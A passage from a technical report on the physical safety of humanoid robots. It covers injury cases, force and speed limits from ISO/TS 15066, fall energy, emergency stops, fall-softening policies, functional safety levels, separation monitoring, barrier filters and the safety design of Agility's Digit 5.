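The five are ordered by the evidence for them, not by how dangerous they are. A fall may well be the worst, and the engineering association IEEE (2025) calls stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deploying humanoids.

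The evidence on striking and crushing comes mostly from older machines. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes three early deaths. In 1979, the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams from behind while he fetched parts from a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan. In 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence in Japan to repair a robot arm and accidentally activated it, and his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off. In 1984, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him.

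Later cases look similar. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who, in 2018, watched a robot complete two cycles and stepped into its area during the third. The arm pushed his head onto a jig, and a probe pierced his skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and an arm ruptured the worker's intestines.

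In all five cases, the worker was inside the robot's working area while it still had power. People who work around a humanoid without barriers are in that position every day. But many factory arms are heavier and stronger than a humanoid's, so we can learn from these cases how bad an injury can be, but little about how often humanoids will cause one.

The known humanoid incidents are milder. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, June 2026) reports that a Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick when he leaned in close. He was reportedly not seriously injured. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) also describes the kick as accidental. Lim adds that a G1 injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance, and that another robot left its track at a sports event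 and ran into a spectator.

According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was functioning "as intended". If so, the child was hurt without any part failing, because the robot correctly performed a kick where a child was standing.

Fire is the hazard with the least evidence. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, but sparks don't show that the battery burned. Still, a fully charged Unitree H2 battery holds 3.5 million joules, and switching off the motors doesn't remove the energy stored in a damaged cell.

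### How fast an arm may hit someone

The usual limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that share space with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes these limits. They are set at the level where adult volunteers began to feel pain. For most parts of the body, the limit for a brief blow is twice the limit for clamping, because a person can move away from a blow.

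To turn a force limit into a speed limit, treat the body part as a mass *m_H* behind a spring of stiffness *k*, and the robot as a mass *m_R*. The energy of the collision depends on the reduced mass

μ = m_H · m_R / (m_H + m_R)

At worst, all of this energy, ½μv², goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/(2k) at a force *F*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

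For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 N for brief contact, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. It estimates a robot arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries. An 8.9 kg arm like KAIST's, carrying nothing, has an effective mass of about 4.5 kg. This makes μ about 4.04 kg and the permitted speed 280/√(4.04 × 25,000), or 0.88 m/s.

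| Body part | Brief limit | Empty arm, 4.5 kg | Arm with a 10 kg bin, 14.5 kg | Whole robot walking, 70 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 0.88 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 1.09 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Hand or finger | 280 N | 1.41 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 1.33 m/s |

These are relative speeds, so someone who walks into a motionless robot at 1.4 m/s already exceeds the limit for the chest. The robot's mass hardly matters for the hand, because a free hand is so light that it moves out of the way. A hand caught against a shelf can't move away, and the limit drops to 140 N. ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, because a force that is harmless from a padded palm can cut when applied by a sharp edge.

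The specification is stricter about contact with the head. It limits clamping force to 130 N on the skull and 65 N on the face but allows no brief blows, so designers have to prevent them. One reason is that the skull is six times as stiff as the chest, so the force rises much faster. Even if blows were allowed up to the clamping limit, the empty arm could move at only about 0.2 m/s. Pain is also a poor guide to head injury, because a blow can damage an eye or the brain without causing much pain at the point of contact.

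Probably none of these limits fit a humanoid. The specification covers arms on fixed or stable bases, and IEEE considers the limits for humanoids "completely unknown". If a humanoid leans or steps into the contact, its effective mass can jump from that of an arm to that of most of its body. The limits also apply only to a planned task with a known co-worker, which excludes a bystander who walks past.

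The boy kicked by a G1 in Xinjiang crouched down in pain, even though Lim puts the robot's kicking force at about 100 N, less than half the limit for brief contact with an adult abdomen. That figure is probably too low for a spinning kick. In the spring model, a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s produces over 400 N. The limit was also measured on adults, so it isn't suitable for a small child.

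### The lawsuit over Figure's impact tests

A California lawsuit concerns much larger forces. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

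The complaint says he had warned them that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Robotics & Automation News reports his claim that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports another figure from the complaint, twenty times the threshold of pain. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that gashed a steel refrigerator door, to a depth reported as anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of an inch. The law firm DDG lists the incident as a near miss. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds an allegation that Figure stopped working to get its emergency stop certified.

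Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court, Notebookcheck reports. No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The claim about force is physically plausible. In the spring model, an arm with an effective mass of 4.5 kg that hits a skull at 5 m/s produces about 2,900 N, and skulls can fracture at a few thousand newtons, depending on where the blow lands and the shape of the object. Many machines can hit this hard, including ordinary factory arms. The harder questions for the court are whether Figure neglected the danger and why it fired him. The allegations concern Figure 02, so they aren't evidence of how hard the newer, padded Figure 03 can hit.

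### The energy of a fall

Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid rod, with its mass spread evenly from feet to head and its feet fixed in place. Its centre of mass starts at a height of L/2. As it falls, its potential energy becomes rotation:

m · g · L/2 = ½ · (mL²/3) · ω²

The head moves at ωL, so when it reaches the floor its speed is

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.8 m/s. The top of a toppling rod lands faster because the lower half transfers some of its energy to the upper half.

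A falling robot's centre of mass stops above the floor because its body has some thickness. If the robot weighs 65 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, it releases 65 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 510 J. This is close to a typical case, since IEEE gives an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg for current humanoids. Agility's Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and would release about twice as much energy over the same drop.

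The result depends on several simplifications. If all the mass were at the robot's middle, the head would land at about 8 m/s. If the robot is already walking forward, some of its walking speed adds to the impact speed. Bending knees or outstretched arms reduce the speed and absorb energy, and slipping feet change the whole motion.

A falling robot usually hits a person before it reaches the floor. At a height *h*, its head moves at √(3g(L − h)), which is 4.2 m/s at 1.1 m, roughly the head height of a crouching worker. The tip of a falling rod has an effective mass of a third of the rod's total mass, here about 22 kg. With these values, the spring model gives a force of about 3,100 N on the worker's skull, 24 times the clamping limit. The model is crude at such forces, but no adjustment to it would make the blow acceptable.

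The robot may then come to rest on the person. IEEE warns that a humanoid can trap whatever is underneath it, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. A 66 kg robot weighs about 650 N, well above the 140 N clamping limit for the chest. The floor may carry much of that weight, but someone pinned under the torso might need help to get out.

### When the emergency stop causes the fall

The usual response to danger from a factory arm is to cut its power and let brakes lock the joints. But a self-balancing robot "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's draft standard for such robots in industry.

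Whether and how the robot falls depends on how the stop works. If the motors lose their torque, the knees buckle and the robot slumps. If brakes lock every joint, a robot standing squarely on both feet may stay up, but one in the middle of a step topples stiffly, like the rod above. It would take about 1.2 seconds to land from a lean of five degrees. IEEE advises assuming that a locked pose is unstable. If the joints only resist motion, as in SONIC's stop, the robot sinks more slowly.

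Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a robot's fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that led to the stop. Suppose a worker comes within reach of a robot moving a 10 kg bin at 0.5 m/s. A bump on the chest would be just within the limit. If someone presses an emergency button that cuts the power, the worker may instead face the robot's 510-joule fall and a falling bin, which lands at 4.4 m/s if dropped from one metre.

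Cutting power may still be the safer choice when a faulty arm keeps hitting someone or an electrical fault is feeding a fire, even if the robot collapses. But it may not free a hand caught in the robot's grip, because heavily geared fingers can stay closed without current. A humanoid therefore needs more than one kind of stop, and a way to choose between them.

### Five ways to make the robot safe

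The times and distances below are rough estimates for a 1.7 m, 65 kg robot that starts at a walking speed of 1 m/s.

| Response | Time | Clear space needed | Can the power go off afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop, standing | about 1.5 s | 0.7 m ahead | no |
| Stop, then kneel or sit | about 3 s | 0.7 m ahead, plus room for the legs | yes, if the posture is stable |
| Stop, then step 2 m away | 5 s or more | 2 m of free floor | no |
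| Braced fall | less than a second | at least 1.7 m in the direction of the fall | yes |
| Braking on a stable wheeled base | 0.5 s | 0.25 m | yes |

A walking robot can't stop at once. The quickest way for a two-legged robot to stop and stay upright is to put a foot on its capture point, the place where a step will bring it to rest. At 1 m/s, that point is 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If the robot has just begun a 0.4-second step, it travels 40 cm before it can place the next foot there, and then needs a little longer to settle.

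Kneeling or sitting takes longer but reduces the danger more. If the robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, a later fall releases about half as much energy, and a stable seated robot needn't fall at all. Agility has chosen this approach for Digit 5, which the company says responds to people by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. A stop and a controlled descent might take three seconds, in which time a person can walk over four metres, so the robot has to start early.

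Stepping away increases the distance to the person, but the robot needs clear floor space and has to keep walking during an emergency. It could also back into someone else. A braced fall is a last resort for when the robot can no longer recover its balance.

A wheeled base avoids most of these difficulties. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it stops within 25 cm, and its brakes can hold it without power. Braking harder than about 4.2 m/s² can still tip it over if its centre of mass is 0.7 m high and 0.3 m behind the front wheels. A wheeled base also can't climb stairs, and it helps only if it is stable by itself. ISO's draft covers two-wheeled balancing robots along with legged ones because both can fall without power.

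A legged robot needs working motors, sensors and balance software to do anything except fall. If one of those has failed, the only remaining protection is distance. As an illustration, not a recommended rule, IEEE describes a keep-clear zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the robot's movement, and a stance from which the robot would fall away from the person. For Digit 5, a circle of that radius would cover 10.3 m², a little over half the floor area of the enclosures Agility wants to eliminate. The zone would fill the whole width of a narrow warehouse aisle.

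### Predicting a fall and softening it

Researchers have begun to train robots to fall with less damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a small network that uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint readings to predict falls that the robot can't avoid. When it predicts one, a second network takes over from the walking controller. They trained and checked the predictor on 81,920 simulated walking sequences with added pushes, slips, trips, delays and sensor errors.

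The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. A more sensitive version gave 0.70 seconds of warning but misclassified 0.16%. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so if the 0.06% rate applied evenly to ordinary work, false alarms would send the robot to the floor about every 33 seconds. The simulations contained far more disturbances than ordinary work does, and push tests on a real G1 produced no false alarms, so the true rate may be lower. Measuring it would take many hours of normal operation.

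Even a perfect prediction would leave people little time. In 0.41 seconds a walking person covers less than 60 cm, a third of the length of a 1.7 m robot.

Meng and colleagues compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Contacts with head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
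| Damping only | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure, a 68% reduction in peak contact force, compares SafeFall with a walking controller that stays active during the fall. Compared with damping, the reduction is 59%. On the real G1, Meng and colleagues measured peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over a tenth of a second. It was 286.1 N·s with SafeFall and 367.1 N·s with damping, a reduction of 22.1%. A similar measure fell by 18% in simulation, so the real test supports the simulated impulse result but doesn't confirm the much larger reduction in peak force.

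Other work also finds that an uncontrolled collapse is a bad way to fall. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several responses in simulation, and cutting all torque was worst on all three of its damage measures. On two of the three, a controller without training for falls did worse than one that held its default pose, so trying to stay upright can damage a robot more than holding a fixed pose.

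In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to avoid falls, soften them and get up afterwards. They started from five recordings of people falling and rising. During training they switched off the simulated robot's actuators for up to a second, so that it had to regain control in mid-fall. When the real G1 suddenly lost its balance, it went into a sideways fall, cushioned it with an arm and stood up again.

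These methods protect the robot but may endanger bystanders. SafeFall's training penalises contact with the head and hands up to 2,000 times as heavily as contact with the torso, thighs or elbows, and includes no penalty for hitting a person. The robot learned to throw out its arms and sometimes twist its waist by 180 degrees, which could swing an elbow into someone the fall would otherwise have missed. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it offers little protection on stairs, where a falling robot could reach people several steps below.

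Engineers could add simulated people to the training and penalise falls towards them. The robot would then need to know where people are before it loses its balance, because 0.41 seconds leaves little time to look for them. Engineers could put a crash-test dummy beside a real robot to test whether this training reduces the force on a person, because measurements on the robot alone can't show that.

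## Safety functions that work without trusting the learned policy

A learned policy will sometimes misinterpret a scene, and nobody can list in advance the scenes where this will happen. Engineers can therefore treat the policy as untrusted. The policy proposes movements, and a separate, much simpler *safety controller* checks whether the robot may carry them out. The safety controller has to track where people are, how fast the robot is moving and how long the robot needs to stop, but it doesn't need the skills for a task such as folding a towel. Because its job is so small, engineers can verify it separately, and it can stay the same when a developer retrains the policy.

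If the policy commands a fast arm movement next to a worker, the safety controller can cap the speed and leave the path unchanged. It can also replace a commanded movement with another, such as sitting down instead of walking on, or stop the robot.

### From sensing to recovery

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot that is carrying a bin. Sensors measure the distance to the worker, and encoders in the joints give the robot's speed. The safety controller needs to receive these measurements without relying on the main computer. If they all pass through that computer and it freezes for a second, the worker may be 1.6 m closer than the last reading showed.

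The decision can be a few lines of arithmetic that compare the measured distance with the distance the robot needs to stop. This arithmetic often runs on a *safety PLC* (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that repeats a short program at a fixed rate and checks itself for faults.

The resulting command has to reach the motors even if the main computer has crashed. The earlier Digit uses EtherCAT, an industrial network, with the safety protocol FailSafe over EtherCAT, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The protocol adds checks to each safety message, so the receiver can detect corrupted or late ones. Designers then have to choose what a motor does when messages stop arriving. Switching off is suitable for a factory arm, but a humanoid could fall if its knee motors switched off.

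Once the worker has passed, the robot has to discard the policy's last action chunk, because it was based on images taken before the interruption and the bin may have shifted in the robot's hands since then. The robot then has to take new images and start slowly from its current posture. If it sat down, it also needs clear floor to stand up again.

### What performance level d means

*Functional safety* is the engineering discipline of making safety functions reliable enough and showing that they are. The standard ISO 13849 grades each function with a *performance level* (PL), which depends partly on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning that it cannot act when needed.

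| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The safety PLC in the earlier Digit provides functions that meet PL d, according to The Robot Report. The heise article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* puts the probability of a dangerous failure at that level between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

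These rates are low for one robot, but failures add up across a fleet. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, accumulates 3.65 million hours a year. At PL d, a given safety function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between about 0.4 and 3.7 times a year. Such a failure injures someone only if the robot needs the function before anyone notices the fault.

Ordinary parts rarely reach PL d by themselves, so engineers use two channels, either of which can stop the machine. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The function is lost only if the second channel fails while the first is already broken and nobody has noticed. If an automatic test finds broken channels every *T* hours, this happens at a rate of about

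λ²T

With a yearly test, the dangerous failure rate is 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside PL d. With a daily test, it falls to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, better than PL e requires, provided the two channels fail independently. But some faults, such as overheating or a shared software bug, disable both channels at once. If only 2% of failures are of this kind, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which keeps the function at PL d however often the test runs.

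This calculation assumes that parts fail at random, so it doesn't apply to a large neural network, which gives the same wrong output every time it receives the same input. A copy on a second computer would make the same mistake, so nearly every failure would affect both channels.

Conventional safety software can also contain built-in mistakes. Its developers limit them by specifying exactly what the program must do, reviewing the code and testing its branches. A policy with 5 billion parameters has no readable branches, and nobody can write an exact specification for "move the bin without hurting anyone". Using testing alone to support a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million hours without such a failure, and retraining could make the result obsolete.

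### How far away the robot has to begin stopping

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops early enough that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Let the person walk at speed *v_h* and the robot at *v_r*. The robot needs a time *t_r* to react and *t_b* to brake at constant deceleration, so it covers half as much ground while braking as it would at full speed. The smallest safe distance is

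S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r · t_r + ½ · v_r · t_b

With the person at 1.6 m/s, the robot at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.3 s and a braking time of 0.7 s, this comes to

1.6 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 2.25 m

The person's walking accounts for over two thirds of that distance, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance.

| Situation | Time to finish | Person covers | Robot covers | Distance needed |
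|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.60 m | 0.65 m | 2.25 m |
| The same, but it must first finish a 0.4 s step | 1.4 s | 2.24 m | 1.05 m | 3.29 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, same deceleration | 0.65 s | 1.04 m | 0.24 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot stops and then sits, taking 3 s | 3.0 s | 4.80 m | about 0.7 m | about 5.5 m |

One extra step adds over a metre. These figures leave out margins for reach and measurement error. Adding 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.1 m for sensor error raises the first result to 3.2 m and the second to 4.2 m.

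A circle with a radius of 3.29 m covers 34 m², nearly twice the area of the plexiglass enclosures that Agility wants to eliminate. But the circle moves with the robot and takes up no space when nobody is inside it. It works best where people rarely pass, because in a busy aisle the robot would spend much of the day stopped. Slowing to half speed when someone first comes into view would let the robot work closer to people.

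The formula assumes that a machine at rest is harmless, but a humanoid standing still on two feet can fall on someone nearby. Suppose Digit 5, which is 1.81 m tall, begins to stop when a person is 1.81 m farther away than the formula requires, so that the person is just out of falling range when it comes to rest. Someone who keeps walking would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, which is probably too little time for the robot to sit down. If people are allowed to come right up to the robot, it has to start sitting down while they are still more than five metres away.

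### Correcting a command instead of stopping

A robot that stops whenever someone passes gets little done. A *control barrier filter* uses the control barrier functions from the section on balance to change the policy's command only as far as a safety rule requires. Engineers first define a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. To keep the robot at least half a metre from a person at distance *d*, they can use

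h = d − 0.5

At every instant, the filter looks for the command *u* that solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h′ ≥ −αh

The first part selects the command closest to the policy's. In the second, *h′* is the rate at which *h* changes, and the constant *α* sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The margin must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Even if it always shrinks as fast as allowed, *h* falls as e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

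With α = 1 per second and a person standing still, the rule limits the robot's approach speed to (d − 0.5) m/s, with d in metres. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2.5 m away, but only 0.6 m/s from 1.1 m away. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s at 1.1 m, directed at 45 degrees to the line between the robot and the person, the robot would move at 0.71 m/s towards the person and 0.71 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot curves round the person.

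If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, that speed counts too. If the person is 1.1 m away, the robot would have to back away at 1 m/s to satisfy the rule. It can stand still only while the person is at least 2.1 m away.

In 2016 Quan Nguyen and colleagues tested barrier functions for foot placement in a simulation of MARLO, a two-legged research robot. The simulated robot walked over randomly spaced stepping stones that required steps of 10 to 100 cm, and placed its feet to within 2 cm. The controller had a perfect model of the robot, which is never available for a real one. *SHIELD*, a 2025 project involving researchers at Caltech, put a filter on top of a learned walking controller on a real Unitree G1, and the robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. To allow for an imperfect model, the researchers trained another network on recordings of the robot's movements. SHIELD therefore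 guarantees a probability of staying safe, and that guarantee depends on how well the network describes the robot.

The filter also depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the reading is 20 cm too long, the robot can come within 30 cm of the person. The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. At 1 m/s, the filter can require a deceleration of 1 m/s² with α = 1 and 2 m/s² with α = 2. The robot in the stopping example can manage only the first, because its limit is 1.4 m/s². A walking robot changes speed mainly when a foot lands, so it may respond too late even if it can brake hard enough.

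Sometimes no command satisfies every rule. If someone is standing on the capture point, where the robot has to step to come to rest, a filter that forbids the step makes the robot fall towards them. Engineers can avoid this by classifying a state as unsafe if the robot can no longer stop in time from it. The filter then intervenes while the robot still has room to take the step that brings it to rest.

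### How Agility arrived at Digit 5

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how one of the company's safety systems created a new hazard. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, Digit fell over. The company later moved a safety PLC onto the robot, where it can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

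Agility also added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to rest and then cuts the power. It works even when communication fails. Agility decided that this still wasn't enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit it has deployed in the field works behind barriers.

Agility's goal for Digit 5, which it presented in September 2026, is *cooperative safety*, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. In an interview with Tech Briefs before the launch, Melonie Wise, then at Agility, contrasted this with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same part at the same time. She said no humanoid was cooperatively safe yet. A robot that meets this more modest goal isn't necessarily safe to hand things to.

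Digit 5 continuously monitors for people with "proprietary AI algorithms and multiple sensor technologies", according to a press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Besides avoiding people, stopping or sitting down, it gives visual and sound signals before it moves, according to *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026). Koetsier describes three layers of protection backed by an independent safety controller, while Claims Journal describes the control mechanism as software-based. Both can be true, since a separate safety controller also runs software. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the safety controller could make the robot sit down if the main computer had crashed.

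Some protection will come from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, will supply a handheld stop device and systems that extend a robot's safety sensing beyond its own sensors. A sensor on a wall could detect a worker coming round a corner before Digit's cameras can. But the robot then depends on a communication link, as it did with Agility's first external controller. If it loses the signal, it has to stop or sit down under control, and one network fault could force every robot in the building to do the same.

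### What independent laboratories have checked

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an outside laboratory approved an earlier version of the Digit robot after a field evaluation at an online retailer's fulfilment site. Agility doesn't name the laboratory but says that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises it for such work. These field audits cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers in how people and the machine interact. Pearl dates Agility's announcement to November 2025.

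Agility overstates this result when it calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", because OSHA's recognition of the laboratory isn't approval of the robot. Agility notes that these evaluations apply only to the site where they take place. The robots it has deployed also work behind barriers, so the result is weak evidence about a newer model that works without barriers.

The launch coverage of Digit 5 reports no certificate for the robot or its detection of people. Agility is aiming for the CE mark it needs to sell the robot in the EU, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026). Agility has also joined NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for AI systems. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has confirmed that the laboratory is competent and impartial enough to evaluate robotic AI systems. But GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve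 robot AI compute and safety* quotes the head of ANSI, the American standards institute, as saying that companies use the laboratory before they go to a third party for certification. NVIDIA also supplies the computer that runs Digit's detection system, so a certificate from a body independent of NVIDIA would be more convincing.

### When the person detector is itself a neural network

Digit 5's protection starts with AI that detects people, so the safety system itself relies on a neural network that is difficult to verify, as does the learned policy it is meant to guard against. Agility's approach isn't unusual. Sárosi finds that recent research on physical safety emphasises using several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions.

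A safety laser scanner is an older alternative that needs no learning. It sweeps a beam across the area around a machine and detects anything that comes too close. Many wheeled warehouse robots use one, but Digit has to walk up to conveyors and shelves, so it can't keep two metres away from every object. A speaker in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says that a robot that meets someone in an aisle first has to recognise "I'm a human, not a stone pillar". A legged robot also tilts as it walks. If a scanner 20 cm above the floor tips forward by five degrees, its beam hits the floor 2.3 m ahead, which is about where the robot has to start reacting to people.

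A person detector is easier to verify than a learned policy because it only has to report whether people are present and where, and engineers can compare its output with labelled images. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that detects people in factories and is meant to improve on light barriers.

The required accuracy is very high, though. Suppose a robot encounters people 20 times an hour. To miss someone no more than once in a million hours, the highest rate allowed at PL d, the detector can overlook only one person in 20 million encounters. If a camera system and a separate depth sensor each miss one person in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will fail in one encounter in a million. But both have trouble detecting a worker behind a stack of bins. If the depth sensor misses one in 20 of the people the camera misses, both will fail once in 20,000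 encounters, or once every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the allowed rate.

Most missed encounters would end harmlessly, because the worker stays out of the way or the robot is doing nothing dangerous. Injuries would therefore be much rarer than missed encounters, but a designer can't count on that when people get used to working near a robot that always stops.

Taking many images doesn't remove the problem either. Ten images a second give the detector plenty of chances to find someone it missed because of motion blur. They help much less with a person whose posture or clothing was rare in the training data, because the detector may miss that person in every image.

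Digit 5 will run its detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos safety software. A safety-rated computer can catch hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, but not gaps in what the network has learned, such as a failure to recognise a crouching person.

Agility Robotics says developers should measure how well the AI performs, find out why it fails and detect failures when they happen. It says they should also monitor robots in use for poor performance and unanticipated conditions. In line with these two principles, the company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety.

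A robot's own logs won't show the workers it failed to detect. A second sensor, perhaps one on the building, could reveal these misses if it records a person where the robot recorded none. Engineers can also make errors less dangerous by having the robot treat every unknown object as a person until it has strong evidence otherwise. The robot then loses working time to false alarms. If one interrupts it for 20 seconds every ten minutes, it loses about 3% of its shift.

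### Stopping without a fall

Even a perfect detector can only trigger a response. In a legged robot, the whole-body controller must carry out the first part of a category 1 stop, and that controller is often a neural network too. When it is, the safety of the stop depends on a second network that engineers can't easily certify.

Industrial machines often have a backup timer that cuts the power if they don't slow down as planned during a stop. On a humanoid, this power cut would cause a fall. The normal power cut at the end of a category 1 stop would also cause a fall, unless the robot has sat down first.

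Redundancy helps less here than with an ordinary emergency stop. Either of two switches can cut the power to a factory arm, but a walking robot usually has just one actuator at each joint and needs nearly all of them to stay upright. If a robot has 12 leg actuators and each fails once in 100,000 hours, one of them fails every 8,300 hours on average. That rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, is worse than the limit for PL a. Not every failure causes a fall, and better actuators would lower the rate, but it would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach PL d.

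Giving the safety controller its own simple routine for sitting down could reduce the dependence on the main controller. Engineers could verify this routine for a limited set of postures and loads, which is more practical than verifying everything the robot can do. The routine might work when both feet are on the ground but fail in the middle of a step, so the robot would have to walk slowly enough near people to finish a step before sitting down.

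The speaker in McKinsey's interview also suggests switching off parts of the robot when a person is near. On a humanoid, this could work for empty arms while the legs keep balancing. But if the arms were holding a 10 kg bin, they would drop it and suddenly shift the robot's weight.

### The worst case and a sensitive skin

Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the Italian robot maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case" in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). This distinction applies to detectors as well as policies. A 99.9% success rate doesn't show what happens in the other 0.1% of cases, and a robot that freezes in those cases is far safer than one that swings its arm.

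Pucci's distinction is a good reason to judge safety functions by their worst case rather than their average, but the worst case always depends on assumptions. The separation distance of 2.25 m assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. For someone running at 3 m/s, the distance would have to be 3.65 m. An engineer can guarantee a limit only under stated conditions, and the employer then has to make sure that the workplace meets them.

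Generative Bionics' humanoid, Gene.01, combines AI with an independent safety control system and a skin of sensors. The skin measures force, pressure, contact, temperature and the distance to nearby objects. The company says the robot can detect a person before contact and slow down or change its movement, according to Lrytas' *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei* (2026).

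A pressure-sensitive skin detects contact in places that cameras miss, such as the far side of a bin or the gap between an arm and the torso. It may also be easier to verify than a camera system, because a rule such as "stop the arm if the pressure exceeds this value" needs no neural network, and a technician can test it by pressing on the skin.

The skin's range limits what it can do. Suppose it detects a person at 20 cm, and an arm moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.02 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s². The arm travels 7 cm before it stops. If the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, they cover 19 cm in that time, for a total of 26 cm, and the two collide. At half the arm's speed, the total falls to about 13 cm and the arm stops in time. The same skin couldn't keep the walking robot, which needs 2.25 m, from hitting someone, and it couldn't stop a fall. Contact sensors can shorten a squeeze but can't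 prevent the initial impact.

Cuts, dirt and worn wiring may also leave dead patches in the skin, so the robot has to test the sensors regularly and slow down when an area stops responding. Generative Bionics plans its first trials with the shipbuilder Fincantieri in a working shipyard in early 2027.

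## Harmful instructions, misjudged scenes and insecure robots

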